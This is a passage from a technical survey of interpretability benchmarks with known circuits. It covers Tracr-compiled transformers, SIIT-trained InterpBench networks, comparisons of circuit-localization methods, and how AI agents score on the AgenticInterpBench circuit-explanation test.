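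Only the sixth step produces ordinary weight matrices. Tracr merges blocks that run side by side into a single layer, splits the attention matrices into the pieces that a standard transformer uses, and fits everything to the required shapes. The user then has a working network, and for the input x, a, x, c its residual stream changes as follows:

| After | Work done | is_x | Output dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
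| Embedding | Stores tokens and positions | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 1 | None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | Marks each x | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 2 | Averages the marks | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | None | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |

Larger programs can reuse smaller ones. One program in *Tracr* measures how well opening and closing parentheses balance by running frac_prevs once for each kind and subtracting the results. Its network has no more layers than the one for frac_prevs, because the second attention layer computes both averages in parallel and the last MLP layer, which frac_prevs leaves unused, does the subtraction.

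### Sorting by counting

Another of Tracr's examples, sort_unique, sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many numbers in the list are smaller, and that count is the number's position in the sorted list. For the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the sorted list has 1 at position 0, 2 at position 1 and 3 at position 2. A second selector then finds the number that belongs at each position, and aggregate moves it there. The program uses this method because RASP cannot step through a list and swap neighbors, as many sorting programs do.

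The counting relies on a RASP operation called selector_width, which returns the number of positions that a selector marks. Attention heads compute averages, so Tracr has to get the count indirectly. The head attends with equal weight to the w marked positions and the extra token at the beginning. It copies a 1 from the extra token and a 0 from everywhere else, so its output y is 1/(1 + w). The next MLP layer then recovers the count as w = 1/y − 1. In the example, the head outputs 1/3 for the number 3, and the MLP layer turns that into 2.

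A single operation in the program therefore becomes two components. The first head computes 1/(1 + w), but the RASP program has no variable for this value. Someone grading a description of this head needs to know both the program and how Tracr builds selector_width.

### The answer key

Tracr's answer key matches each component that computes something to a variable, and each variable to a subspace, which is the set of dimensions Tracr reserved for it. For frac_prevs, the key lists is_x for the first MLP layer and the output for the head in the second attention layer, along with the dimension that holds each. The graph from the first step also shows which variables each component reads, and the encoding shows whether a variable is categorical or numerical.

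A grader with this key can reject a claim that the first MLP layer passes on a running count of x's, because the network has no dimension for a count. The key has no English descriptions, so if an agent answers in prose, a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether the answer matches the variable.

An answer key like this can also be used to test methods for comparing networks that do the same task in different ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used RASP to hard-code six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with the sequence 1 to 10, and two count to detect duplicates. They then made 100 variants of each transformer and tested a method that compares two networks' internal activations to tell whether they use the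 same procedure. The average similarity among the four sorting procedures was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting.

### What Tracr leaves out

Compiled networks have no layer norm, a step in standard transformers that rescales the residual stream before a component reads it. Tracr stores the value of a numerical variable as a number in one dimension of the residual stream, so rescaling would change the value.

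The programmer also cannot freely combine selectors. In RASP, a selector can mark the positions that meet either of two conditions, and Weiss and colleagues use this in a version of sorting that handles duplicates. Such a selector is hard to compile. If a head adds the scores for the two conditions, positions that meet both get 2, positions that meet one get 1, and the rest get 0. After the multiplication by 100, these become 200, 100 and 0, so softmax gives nearly all the weight to positions that meet both conditions, when it should give equal weight to every position that meets at least one. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other choice of scores solves this in general if the two conditions use separate variables.

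The usual workaround is to create a new variable that holds pairs of values. Combining two variables with ten values each takes 100 dimensions and an extra MLP layer. Tracr programmers have to do this themselves, because doing it automatically would break the one-to-one match between selectors in the program and attention heads in the network. Duplicates in a list are easier to fix, by adding a small fraction of its position to each number so that no two are equal.

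An attention head decides where to attend by comparing variables, which must be categorical. It can average a numerical variable, as the head in frac_prevs does, but it can copy a categorical variable only if it attends to a single position, because the average of two different one-hot vectors does not represent any value.

Some restrictions come from RASP itself. Its selectors are binary, so they cannot give some tokens slightly more weight than others, as a trained attention head can. RASP programs also return one definite output, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and many components in real circuits only raise or lower some of those probabilities. By default, a compiled network can also attend to later tokens, which most language models cannot, although Tracr has a setting that prevents this.

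Tracr aligns its variables with individual dimensions of the residual stream, so an investigator can often see what a compiled network is doing just by printing its activations. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the dimensions to hide this alignment, and note that compressing the residual stream would hide it more thoroughly. They regard success on compiled networks as a minimum standard for an interpretability tool.

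### A supply of programs

A benchmark needs many networks, and RASP is awkward to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to generate the programs with language models. They asked a version of GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each of 121 small tasks, such as sorting a sequence, finding its median, checking for a palindrome or swapping the first and last elements. The model got 49 right, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand.

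A program counted as correct only if it passed five checks. It had to run without errors and give the same outputs as an ordinary Python function on 1,000 test inputs. It then had to pass Tracr's validator and compile successfully. Finally, the compiled transformer had to give the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs. The last three checks are necessary because a correct RASP program does not always compile into a correct transformer.

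Thurnherr and Scheurer then set aside 20 of the programs as examples for the prompt and tested several models on the other 101. GPT-4-turbo did best, writing 57 correct programs when given all 20 examples and up to five attempts at each task. Claude 3 Opus managed 46%. GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96% of the time when asked to write Python programs for the same tasks, so the difficulty was mostly with RASP. The researchers suspect that the models had seen very little RASP in training.

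The failures were concentrated among the longer programs. When Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each task by the number of RASP operations in its program, GPT-4-turbo's score fell to 0.29 out of 1. These models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably do much better.

Most of the programs in the set are short, with around six RASP operations, though the longest has 43. The largest network has 2.7 million parameters. About 40 of the 121 programs just change each number on its own, for instance by taking its square root. These programs are weak tests of an agent meant to explain circuits, because a single MLP layer can compute the whole program.

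A program's source code can mislead a grader. For example, the program that checks for prime numbers contains a Python loop that tries possible divisors. Tracr runs this loop during compilation and stores the answers in a lookup table, so the finished network never does any division. If an agent reported that the network uses trial division, a grader who compared the report with the source code could wrongly mark it correct.

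### Other compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language and compiler that allow loops. An ALTA network uses the same weights in every layer, so each layer is one pass through the loop, and the network can stop when a variable marks the computation as finished. One example program computes whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. In each layer, the next position takes the result from its left neighbor and flips it if its own digit is 1. For 1, 0, 1, the results after two layers are 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means the number of 1s is even.

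ALTA also makes some MLP layers much smaller. When an operation depends on several variables, Tracr's lookup table has an entry for every combination of their values. ALTA lets the programmer write rules for only the combinations that matter, and each rule uses one hidden unit. Suppose a layer has to recognize 1,000 five-letter words, with each letter in a separate variable. A full table needs 26⁵ entries, or almost 12 million, while ALTA needs about 1,000 rules. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) reduces the number of weights further, in part by storing yes-or-no variables in one dimension instead of two.

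Shaw and colleagues kept several of Tracr's simplifications. ALTA networks have no layer norm, use all-or-nothing attention, do not produce probabilities, and can do only limited arithmetic. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of the wider field, finds that such compilers can still handle only small programs and a narrow range of operations.

Several newer projects put programs into existing language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) explains that the architecture makes this difficult. Tracr assumes that nothing rescales the residual stream, that MLP layers can add constants and that each position has a fixed code, but current language models often break all three assumptions. The paper's method calculates circuits that fit these models and writes them directly into pretrained weights, with fewer than 0.06% of the values nonzero. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) starts from a network compiled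 by Tracr and trains a language model to reproduce its internal representations. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on a project that compiled a simple processor into the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, and adds layers that exactly reproduce a small trained network's calculations.

These hybrids might make harder tests than a Tracr network, because an agent would have to find the known mechanism among billions of ordinary weights. The ground truth would cover only the inserted part. If that part is as sparse as the circuits in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, an agent might find it by looking for unusual weights.

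### Weights written by language models

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks without using a compiler, training the networks or testing them. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs, compared with 517 in the original experiment. To check that Astra was not recalling a network from its training data, they also asked it for networks that play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. These networks scored about 515 on average.

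The models do informally what Tracr does by fixed rules. They choose a strategy, decide what each unit should compute, and set the weights. In the original Breakout network, the first layer computes where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and the second moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and the network ignores the bricks.

Astra describes its design along with the weights, and Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks with a description of every unit could become test cases for interpretability methods. These networks could cover a wider range of tasks than RASP does. The descriptions would need checking, because a language model can make mistakes that a compiler would not. For the Breakout network, two models that had only the weights, the architecture and the rules of the game arrived at the same account as Astra's description. The programs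 they wrote from that account chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

Networks written this way look much more like Tracr's than like trained ones. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examines 21 transformers that language models wrote for language tasks. In these transformers, 99% of the parameters are exactly zero, and most of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two.

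The method also seems to need a task that a short program can solve. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Training the same architecture on example images gave 97%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%.

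## Training networks to follow a known circuit

Compiled networks provide reliable ground truth, but they look very little like trained ones. In a Tracr network, most weights and activations are zero, every feature has its own dimension, and the computation uses only a small part of the network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers cannot tune circuit-finding methods on networks this unrealistic. Lindner and colleagues, who built Tracr, also warn that a sound method might fail on compiled networks because it relies on something only trained networks have.

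The two main remedies are to compress a compiled network into fewer dimensions and to train a new network under constraints that make it follow the compiled network's circuit.

### Compressing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues tried compression first. They took a compiled network whose residual stream has D dimensions and added a matrix W that maps D dimensions to a smaller number, d. Every component writes to the stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W, so the whole network shares one compression. They froze all the other weights and trained W to minimize the sum of two losses:

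L = L_out + L_layer

L_layer = sum over layers i of (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))²

L_out measures how far the compressed network's final output is from the original's. In L_layer, hᵢ(x) is the output of layer i in the original network for input x, and ĥᵢ(x) is the output of the same layer in the compressed network. L_layer penalizes a compressed network that gets the right final output through different intermediate results. It is meant to ensure that the known circuit still describes how the compressed network works.

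On frac_prevs, training cut the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no effect on performance. Lindner and colleagues found that, at eight dimensions, W had dropped the dimensions for the letters a, b and c, which the task does not need. The letter x, the variable is_x and the output mostly kept their own dimensions, although the first two overlapped somewhat because they carry nearly the same information. The position features shared directions, the kind of superposition that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks.

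The results were worse for the sorting program sort_unique. Its compressed version still sorted almost perfectly but encoded target positions differently from the original. The average cosine similarity between the two versions' layer outputs stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction.

This happened even though training could change only W and L_layer penalized exactly this kind of departure. Using a separate matrix for each layer, or retraining the other weights too, might give a more realistic network, but it would also let the network depart further from the program. Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback because the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth. Compression also leaves unused components entirely zero, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

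### Interchange intervention training

The second remedy starts from a network with random weights. Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the interchange intervention as a training signal. It needs a reference, which is a network or program whose mechanism is known, and a map from each working component of the reference to a component of the network being trained. Components on this map are called aligned, and the rest are called unaligned.

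At each step, the algorithm picks a base input b, a source input s and one component V of the reference. It runs the reference on b, but with V set to the value it has on s. It then does the same to the network in training with the aligned component V′, and penalizes any difference between the two outputs:

L_IIT = Loss(R(b; V ← s), N(b; V′ ← s))

R is the reference, N is the network in training, and the arrow marks the swap. Loss is cross-entropy for categories and squared error for numbers. In the earlier frac_prevs example, the base input is c, x, a and the source input is x, x, a. Replacing the first MLP layer's output on the base with its output on the source makes the compiled network output 1, 1, 2/3. The trained network has to give the same answer when the same swap is made in its own first MLP layer.

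A second loss covers ordinary behavior. With no swap, the network should produce the correct output y for the base input:

L_behavior = Loss(y, N(b))

These two losses never touch the unaligned components, so those components can do hidden work. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them aligned. Such a network could, for instance, add up these values:

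| Node | Formula | Value for b = 1 | Value for s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (aligned) | 3x | 3 | 12 |
| B (unaligned) | x + 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C (unaligned) | 1 − x | 0 | −3 |
| Output | 3x + 2 | 5 | 14 |

The network's outputs are always correct because B and C always add up to 2. If A takes its value from the source input, the output is 12 + 2 + 0 = 14, which is also correct, so both losses are zero. But if B takes its value from the source input, the output changes from 5 to 8, although B is supposed to have no effect on the output. Node A also does not contain the whole computation, since the 2 comes from B and C.

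The same gap could make the answer key for frac_prevs wrong. Suppose the first attention layer, which is idle in the compiled network, computes the running fraction of x's, the first MLP layer copies that fraction, and the aligned head in the second attention layer passes it on. Swapping the full output of either aligned component would still give the expected result every time, but the answer key would wrongly label the MLP layer as marking each x.

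Geiger and colleagues gave a proof that zero loss guarantees that the network faithfully matches the reference. Gupta explains on a later web page about InterpBench that the proof covers only interventions on aligned components, so it does not rule out cases like these.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), the method behind InterpBench, adds a third loss. It swaps an unaligned component U and requires the output to stay correct for the base input:

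L_strict = Loss(y, N(b; U ← s))

This penalizes node B above and the first attention layer that keeps a hidden count of x's. Gupta also tried blocking the training signal outside the circuit and freezing the weights there, but neither worked as well.

SIIT still allows an unaligned component to contribute a constant. If B and C were both always 1, the network would compute 3x + 2 correctly, and swapping their values between inputs would not reveal their contribution.

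### The InterpBench networks

InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers trained with SIIT. One implements a circuit from the literature, and the other 85 follow circuits compiled by Tracr. Gupta and colleagues ran their main experiments on 16 of those 85 and added the other 69 later, including 59 based on programs from TracrBench. Khan and colleagues built their agent benchmark on the same collection.

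Gupta and colleagues gave most of the networks more attention heads than the compiled networks had, up to four per layer where Tracr usually needs one or two. They aligned each compiled head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer, which left several heads outside the circuit. They trained each of the main 16 networks until it scored 100% on two tests with held-out inputs. The first test checked that swapping an aligned component had the same effect as in the compiled network, and the second checked that swapping an unaligned component had no effect. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU.

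Each network performs one small task. Besides frac_prevs, the first 16 include networks that remove consecutive duplicates, label messages as spam if they contain certain words, and tell whether a word's length is odd or even. Well over half of the TracrBench additions apply a function such as a cube root to each number separately. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso reviewed the networks then available and found that some tasks did not work as intended and others were pure memorization. They considered five, including frac_prevs, the most robust.

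The network based on published research does indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers found in GPT-2 small. One head detects which name occurs twice, a second passes this information on, and a third raises the scores of the other names.

Gupta and colleagues compared this network with GPT-2 small by swapping one component at a time and counting how often the answer changed. In their network, swapping a component in the circuit changed the answer at least 48% of the time, and swapping one outside it changed the answer at most 0.1% of the time. In GPT-2 small, the averages were 2.8% inside the published circuit and 0.9% outside it, and some components outside had more effect than some inside. The GPT-2 figures exclude its first MLP layer,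 which the published analysis had not studied and which changed the answer 99.9% of the time. The published circuit is therefore doubtful as ground truth for GPT-2. The semi-synthetic network is also unrealistic in one respect, because its circuit is much more sharply separated from the rest of the network.

### How realistic the networks are

The most visible improvement over Tracr is in the weights. For frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight histograms of the Tracr and SIIT networks with that of a naturally trained network of the same size. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the SIIT network. This is weak evidence that the SIIT and naturally trained networks are organized alike, because shuffling a network's weights would not change its histogram.

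Another check compares how the networks' accuracy changes under ACDC, a circuit localization method that prunes connections that seem unimportant. The researchers ran ACDC at many thresholds, each time replacing the components it pruned away with their average values and measuring the remaining accuracy. If two networks resemble each other, their accuracy should rise and fall together as the threshold changes. Over five tasks, the correlation with naturally trained networks averaged 0.80 for SIIT networks and 0.57 for Tracr networks. ACDC also tended to find the correct circuit more easily in Tracr networks than in SIIT ones.

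Plain IIT came slightly closer to natural training on both checks, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to mean much, but suggest that the higher correlation comes from the components that IIT leaves unrestricted.

The remaining check is whether the circuit consists of the components labeled in the answer key. In the main 16 SIIT networks, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output, and the largest effect was 9%, in the network for frac_prevs. Under plain IIT, several components outside the circuit had large effects. The key is still imperfect, because swapping one labeled component in the network that returns its input had no effect.

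Part of the original complaint still applies. Gupta and colleagues did not use the networks to test methods for finding features, because a network that does a single task has too few features to show superposition.

### Ranking the localization methods

With known circuits, researchers can grade circuit localization directly. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the main 16 networks:

- ACDC works backward from the output and deletes each connection whose removal has little effect, measuring the effect by intervention.
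- Subnetwork probing (SP) uses training to learn a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving the behavior. One version masks components and another masks connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from the network's gradients, which measure how much the output would change after a tiny change in each activation.
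- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs, which usually gives better estimates.

The measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is roughly the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above a connection outside it, so 0.5 is guessing. ACDC did best overall:

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC has the higher score |
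|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| SP on connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than every method except EAP-IG. The evidence that it beats SP on connections is weak, because an effect of 0.541 is close to no difference and a p-value of 0.028 is not very strong evidence when there are ten pairs of methods to compare. I would treat the top three as tied. The gap between ACDC and SP on components is much clearer. This result is new, since an earlier comparison that relied mostly on circuits found by hand could not distinguish the two methods.

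Later work suggests that the methods miss real connections more often than they add false ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested EAP, EAP-IG and its own method, CircuitLasso, on the same 16 networks. Missed connections made up 72% to 81% of each method's errors. On average, EAP-IG missed 1.65 connections per network and CircuitLasso missed 1.90.

Some of these connections may be missing from the network. SIIT's losses act on whole components and constrain the connections between them only indirectly, so the list of connections is less certain as ground truth than the list of components. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, had a related problem when they reused ten InterpBench networks. Keeping only the listed connections could cut off contributions that the network needed, so they kept every outgoing connection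 of each component in the circuit.

The *MIB* benchmark (2025) reports a similarly puzzling result. It mostly tests localization on pretrained language models, whose true circuits are unknown, so it also includes one network with a known circuit, a SIIT network trained for IOI specifically for the benchmark. A version of EAP-IG did best on this network with an AUROC of 0.81, while versions of EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection by intervention instead of estimating it, scored 0.28, well below the 0.44 for random rankings.

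Exact patching was the best method for the same task in GPT-2, though the score there measured preserved behavior rather than agreement with a known circuit. *MIB* offers two possible reasons for the method's poor results elsewhere. It is so slow that the researchers gave it fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Neither reason explains well why it would do worse than chance.

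### Small gradients

EAP and SP may have scored low because of how the test networks were trained. Both methods rely on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in the SIIT networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed 100% of the intervention tests. ACDC does not rely on gradients, so the small gradients could also explain a ranking that puts it above EAP and SP.

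Gupta and colleagues reply that EAP-IG also uses gradients and did about as well as ACDC. This shows that the gradients still contain usable information, but it does not show that the test is unbiased. EAP-IG samples gradients at several points, so it may avoid the flat regions where a single gradient, like the one EAP uses, is close to zero.

Results from other networks are mixed. Geng and colleagues used both methods to find circuits of a fixed size and measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network. On two of the ten InterpBench networks, EAP's circuits agreed with the full network only 26% and 59% of the time, while EAP-IG's always did. On the other eight, EAP's circuits agreed at least 95% of the time. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the largest gap in EAP-IG's favor was about eight points. The gap was also small on *MIB*'s SIIT network, where one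 version of EAP-IG scored lower than every version of EAP. Plain EAP is probably the weaker method, but the results from the first 16 networks seem to overstate the gap.

Very small gradients make these simple networks harder for some methods, which also weakens the usual argument for such benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, reasoning that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones. That follows only if the simple networks are easier in every respect that matters to the method.

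### When components outside the circuit matter

SIIT trains networks using activation swaps between inputs, so Gupta and colleagues also tested the networks with other kinds of ablation. When they replaced one component at a time with its average value, only components in the circuit had much effect. But when they replaced components with zero, at least one component outside the circuit affected the output in eight of the 16 networks. The worst case was the network that compares the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, where zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. In the spam network, zeroing the component in the circuit had no effect, but zeroing one outside it changed 10% of the outputs.

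Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true. But they argue that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable, because a component may never normally output zero. They also found that most of the troublesome components had small outputs that varied little between inputs. This is consistent with SIIT, which allows components to make constant contributions. If node B in the earlier example always outputs 1, swapping or averaging its output changes nothing, but setting it to zero changes the answer from 5 to 4. A few components fit this explanation less well, and the researchers left them unexplained.

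Gupta and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values at the same time. This would change nothing if those components really were constant, so the constant-contribution defense does not cover this test. Accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. For frac_prevs, accuracy fell to zero when an output had to be within 0.05 of the right value to count as correct. It was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25 and 99% with a tolerance of 0.5, but these are very loose standards for a fraction between 0 and 1, since a network that always answered 1/2 would never be off by more than 0.5.

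Gupta and colleagues reply that changing so many components at once can push any network into states it never normally enters, and that trained networks have the same problem. Work by Geng and colleagues supports the second point. They made pairs of equally large circuits and checked which one did better on a standard score. The score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full network's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They then checked whether the better-scoring circuit also gave the network's actual answer more often on new inputs.

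On the InterpBench networks, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 1% to 16% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other inputs, and in 8% to 70% when they were zeros. For four tasks in pretrained language models, the corresponding ranges were 4% to 8% and 19% to 53%, so zero ablation is also misleading outside SIIT networks. The comparison somewhat favors replacement from other inputs, because Geng and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to decide which circuit was better.

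They also found that replacing everything outside the official InterpBench circuits with activations from other inputs left the network's answer unchanged at least 97% of the time. This is much better than the averages above, but all ten networks come from the later additions to InterpBench, which used stricter training.

### Several circuits in one network

Anders and Garriga-Alonso developed the stricter training while trying to make semi-synthetic networks with polysemantic neurons. They suspected that because the original method swaps only one unaligned component at a time, two of them could both learn to perform the circuit's computation, and a later layer could ignore whichever output differed from the rest. Their version gives each unaligned component a 50% chance of being swapped at every step, so any combination can occur. They also added the three losses into a single loss. The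 original algorithm had adjusted the weights for each loss in turn, so each adjustment optimized a different objective.

They then trained circuits for four tasks into the same transformer: checking whether parentheses balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing ones, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every repeated letter. Each input begins with a token that identifies the task. They gave each circuit its own attention heads but had all the circuits share one MLP layer, hoping that training would produce neurons that serve more than one task.

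When the tasks are combined, an interchange intervention can take its source input from a different task, and swapping the task token may leave the network having to check parentheses in a string of letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso dealt with this problem by replacing any symbol that didn't belong to the task with a random one that did.

The researchers ran out of time before checking whether any neuron was polysemantic. Tasks that share a layer do not necessarily produce polysemantic neurons, because each task can use separate neurons if the layer has enough of them. The researchers chose not to force tasks onto the same neurons because they wanted any overlap to arise from training, as it does in ordinary networks.

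They had planned to use the networks to test sparse autoencoders, a popular method for separating the features that a layer stores together. They point out that if an autoencoder did not find the expected features, it would be hard to tell whether the autoencoder was at fault or SIIT had not produced the intended mechanism.

Larger networks make the training harder because each additional unaligned component doubles the number of combinations of these components. A network with 20 of them has about a million combinations, and training can sample only some of these. Gupta later said of InterpBench, "Was this useful? Not really. Things don't scale." Gupta adds that even the Tracr circuits took a long time to get working, and that superposition between components would have to be added artificially.

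To test whether their comparison method detects a shared mechanism, Sun and Toneva later used SIIT to train many different networks to follow the same program. These networks have two to six layers and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. The widest residual streams are wider than GPT-2 small's, but each network does only one task.

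## How agents score on circuits with a known answer

Each of InterpBench's small networks comes with a record of which component carries out which step of a program. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues used these records to build AgenticInterpBench, a test for agents that explain circuits. It uses 84 of the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained with SIIT and leaves out IOI, a task whose published circuit Claude Opus 4.1 could describe from memory when Haklay and colleagues asked about it.

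The 84 circuits contain 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads, for a total of 163 components. For each circuit, the agent receives the names of the components, up to five example inputs with their outputs, and tools for running Python code on the network. It does not receive the RASP program. It has to give each component one of five tags, describe in a sentence what the component does, and say what task the whole network performs.

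### Turning programs into an answer key

Khan and colleagues wrote the reference answers from the RASP program and a map supplied with InterpBench. The map links each working component of the compiled network to the component that Gupta and colleagues aligned with it during training.

For frac_prevs, the map has two entries. The first links the variable is_x to the first MLP layer of the trained network, so the reference note describes this layer as computing a feature for whether the token at each position is x. The second links the running fraction to attention head L1H2 (the third head in the second layer, since layers and heads are numbered from 0). Its note describes the head as aggregating the fraction by attending over previous positions. The key also records that this head uses the feature from the MLP layer.

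The tags describe the same roles more abstractly, and each one corresponds to a kind of RASP operation:

| Tag | What the component does | RASP operation | Component type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INDICATOR | Detects a property of the current token and gives a yes-or-no signal | Elementwise test | MLP layer | 15 |
| MAPPER | Turns the value at each position into another value | Elementwise operation | MLP layer | 72 |
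| COMBINER | Merges two or more earlier results | Elementwise operation on several sequences | MLP layer | 33 |
| AGGREGATOR | Summarizes several positions, for example as a count or a fraction | aggregate or selector_width | Attention head | 32 |
| ROUTER | Copies content from one position to another | select by position, then aggregate | Attention head | 11 |

### Two judges and the lower score

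A program can grade tags by checking for a match, but grading descriptions requires interpreting them. Khan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges for this, although both models were also among the agents tested. Each judge compares the agent's sentence about a component with the reference note and scores it 0 if it is wrong, 1/2 if it is partly right and 1 if it is correct. Descriptions of the whole task are graded only as right or wrong. When the judges disagree, the lower score counts.

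To check the judges, two graduate students in computer science rated 110 component descriptions and 62 task descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between raters, is 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. The students' kappa was 0.80 for components and 0.96 for tasks. Kappa between the lower human rating and the lower judge rating was 0.75 for components and 0.86 for tasks. The judges therefore agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other, at least on explanations this short.

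Each judge accepted its own model's task descriptions slightly more often than the other judge did. GPT-5.4 accepted 73% of its own descriptions, while Gemini accepted 67% of GPT-5.4's. Gemini accepted 90% of its own, while GPT-5.4 accepted 85% of Gemini's. The bias is too small to matter here, because both judges ranked the four models in the same order on tasks.

### HyVE at work on frac_prevs

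HyVE, Khan and colleagues' agent, is not allowed to intervene on a component during the observation stage but must do so during the validation stage. It is instructed to treat a hypothesis as refuted if the validation result is ambiguous. After examining every component, it assigns the tags and writes the descriptions.

In one run on frac_prevs, HyVE used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model. It first recorded the output of the first MLP layer for the letters x, a, b and c. The output for x differed from the other outputs by a vector of length 2.65, while those outputs differed from each other by only 0.04 to 0.07. HyVE hypothesized that the layer detects the letter x and writes the same signal for it at every position.

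HyVE then tested this by swapping the layer's outputs for x and c in both directions. The normalized effects were 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 would be a complete switch. HyVE correctly tagged the layer as an INDICATOR, and its sentence closely matched the reference note.

Head L1H2 is harder. Khan and colleagues describe a HyVE plan to replace the head's output with its average, on sequences with different fractions of x's, and check whether the damage varied with the fraction. This experiment could show that the head is needed, but not whether it attends evenly to all positions up to the current one or mostly to the x's. One of HyVE's descriptions of L1H2 claimed that the head prefers the x's, and it received half marks because the program averages over all positions equally.

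That half mark is justified only if the program accurately describes the trained head. SIIT compares a network's outputs after swapping activations, but it does not directly constrain attention patterns. Someone would have to check the trained head's attention pattern to be sure the agent was wrong.

HyVE also described the whole task correctly.

### What four models scored

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with three commercial models and with Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a smaller model that they ran on their own hardware. The last two rows of the table are guessing rules, calculated from the number of components with each tag:

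| Model or rule | Correct tags | Component descriptions | Correct tasks | Successful code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| MAPPER for MLP layers, AGGREGATOR for heads | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Always MAPPER | 0.44 | – | – | – |

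An agent could tag 64% of the components correctly without examining the network. Each component's name shows whether it is an MLP layer or an attention head, and in this answer key every MLP layer has one of three tags and every head has one of the other two. Answering MAPPER for every MLP layer and AGGREGATOR for every head would get 104 of the 163 components right. The tag scores are less impressive against this baseline than against always answering MAPPER, which gets 72 right, or 44%. Claude got about 25 more right than the stronger baseline, and Qwen about five more.

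This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because they did not know which tags were most common. Still, Qwen tagged two thirds of the components correctly but got three quarters of the tasks wrong, so an agent can evidently choose correct tags without much understanding.

The scores for component descriptions are more informative, but Gemini's average of 0.59 is hard to interpret because a description can earn half marks. The share of its descriptions that were fully correct could be anywhere from 18%, if the rest were all partly right, to 59%, if the rest were all wrong.

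No model was best at everything. Claude beat Gemini on tags by about five components, which may be luck. Gemini's lead on tasks looks more reliable. When Khan and colleagues ran each model three times on a subset of 31 circuits, Gemini averaged 0.86 on tasks (standard deviation 0.01) and Claude averaged 0.72 (standard deviation 0.05).

### Where the runs broke down

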